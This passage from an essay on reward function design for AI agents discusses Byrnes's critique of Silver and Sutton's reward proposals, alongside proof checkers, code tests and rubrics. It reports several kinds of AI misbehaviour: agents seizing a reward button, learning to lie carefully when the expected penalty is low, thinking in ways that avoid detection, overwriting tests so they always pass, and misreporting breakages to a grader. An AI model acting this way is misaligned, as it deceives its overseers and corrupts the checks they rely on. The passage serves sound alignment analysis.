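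Byrnes answers with the example of someone who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after the money has arrived and she has checked how the agent got it. She doesn't have to understand the agent's business plan, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. If the agent can learn from such rare rewards, developers could get a very profitable system without making it care about anyone.

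Byrnes does not offer the button as a solution to alignment. He compares it to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and promising more in return for obedience, and he says the agent will seize the button once it can. He also thinks the button would fail for alignment research even before then, because people can't reliably tell a correct argument in that field from one that is merely convincing.

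His example shows that judging results removes the need to score steps, but the person pressing the button has to be able to recognise success.

Another commenter says ordinary human feedback would deal with most of Byrnes's examples, because while the agent's values are forming, it is too weak to force anyone to approve of it, and any attempt would earn disapproval. Byrnes replies that this is like claiming a chess program that has learned not to lose its queen can never discover a queen sacrifice. An agent that keeps learning and searching can later find strategies that failed or didn't exist earlier. This is a good reply if the agent plans, but it is weaker if the agent mostly repeats what has worked.

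A defender of Silver could also reply that developers will have time to experiment before agents can do irreversible damage. Byrnes objects that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution developers could realistically use. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that experiments will fail.

Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. He accepts that this would reduce the danger but thinks it would remove the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. He points out that Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues at DeepMind designed MONA to avoid such strategies.

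### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes has since tried to work out what a better reward function would look like. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that the trouble comes from rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Such a reward can penalise lying only when the agent is caught. If a lie gains the agent 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 10, lying increases its expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 1%, which gives the agent a reason to lie more carefully.

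His *Reward Function Design* (2025) looks to human social instincts for an alternative. He imagines an all-powerful being offering to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a distant planet full of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. In his terms, the human brain's reward depends partly on what a person is thinking.

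A reward like this has to depend on a thought that the reward system cannot detect directly. Byrnes gives the example of a person who is afraid of spiders. If only the sight of a spider produced negative reward, she would learn to solve the problem by closing her eyes. The brain therefore needs to extend the negative reward from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby.

It also has to stop later experience from undoing this. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people while they are present and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn that it is fine to harm friends who aren't in the room. An artificial version might learn what human distress is from real encounters and then keep that knowledge fixed while the agent plans.

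Byrnes offers these as ways of thinking about the problem rather than as a finished design, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he asks other researchers to work on it. An artificial version would have to read the agent's thoughts, and Hibbard's belief-based reward faces the same obstacle. If it read them imperfectly, the reward could also teach the agent to think in ways that avoid detection, just as an imperfect behavioural reward can teach it to lie carefully.

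### Proof checkers and tests

Developers already train agents on rewards that need no human judgement of each answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and software checks whether each proof is valid. According to Silver and Sutton, the program began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker, and became the first program to reach a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

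People still decide what the program should prove and how to express it formally. If they mistranslate a problem, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But the agent can't earn reward with a proof that only looks convincing, and people can inspect a statement before training begins.

Tests for computer programs are less reliable, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of the agent's programs are correct, then about 95% of those that earn the reward are correct:

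0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

If a problem is so hard that only 1% of its programs are correct, the figure falls to 17%:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

About five in six rewards then go to incorrect programs, and training reinforces whatever made them pass the tests. An agent with access to the tests may also replace them with code that always reports success. Byrnes gives this as an example of a misdirected reward.

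In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's essay cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as evidence of how easily such training teaches models to cheat. Byrnes expected AI companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon through ordinary debugging. But METR's account of OpenAI agents trying to fool an automatic scorer in July 2026 suggests that more capable systems still have the general problem.

### Written principles and rubrics

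A proof checker can't test whether a letter of condolence is kind. For tasks like writing one, developers can have a language model compare answers according to written principles, or score them with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. People usually choose the principles and criteria, and the model applies them to far more answers than people could read.

A rubric brings back the problem of choosing numbers, but for each criterion instead of each step. Suppose the soda-can robot writes a daily report that earns 5 points for admitting every breakage and 1 point for each of five features of good style. An honest report with two of those features earns 7 points, while a polished report that obviously leaves out a broken mug earns 5. But if the grading model has no view of the office, it may give all 10 points to a polished report that falsely claims nothing broke.

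The table compares what people contribute to each source of reward and where an agent could exploit it.

| Source of reward | What people decide | What the agent could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Which statements to prove and how to formalise them | A mistake in the formal statement |
| Tests for code | What the tests should cover | Untested inputs or access to the tests |
| Rubric applied by a model | The criteria and their points | Missing criteria and the model's errors |
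| Measured signals adjusted by feedback | The goal and how satisfied they are | The instruments and the people |

Recent evidence suggests that model-based judgements are most reliable where an answer is easiest to check. The AI labels in *PRO-Step* were much more reliable for answers than for intermediate reasoning. The checklists in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewarded answers that named a medical item without analysing it. A doctor might notice the missing analysis, but the model is trained on the checklist's score.
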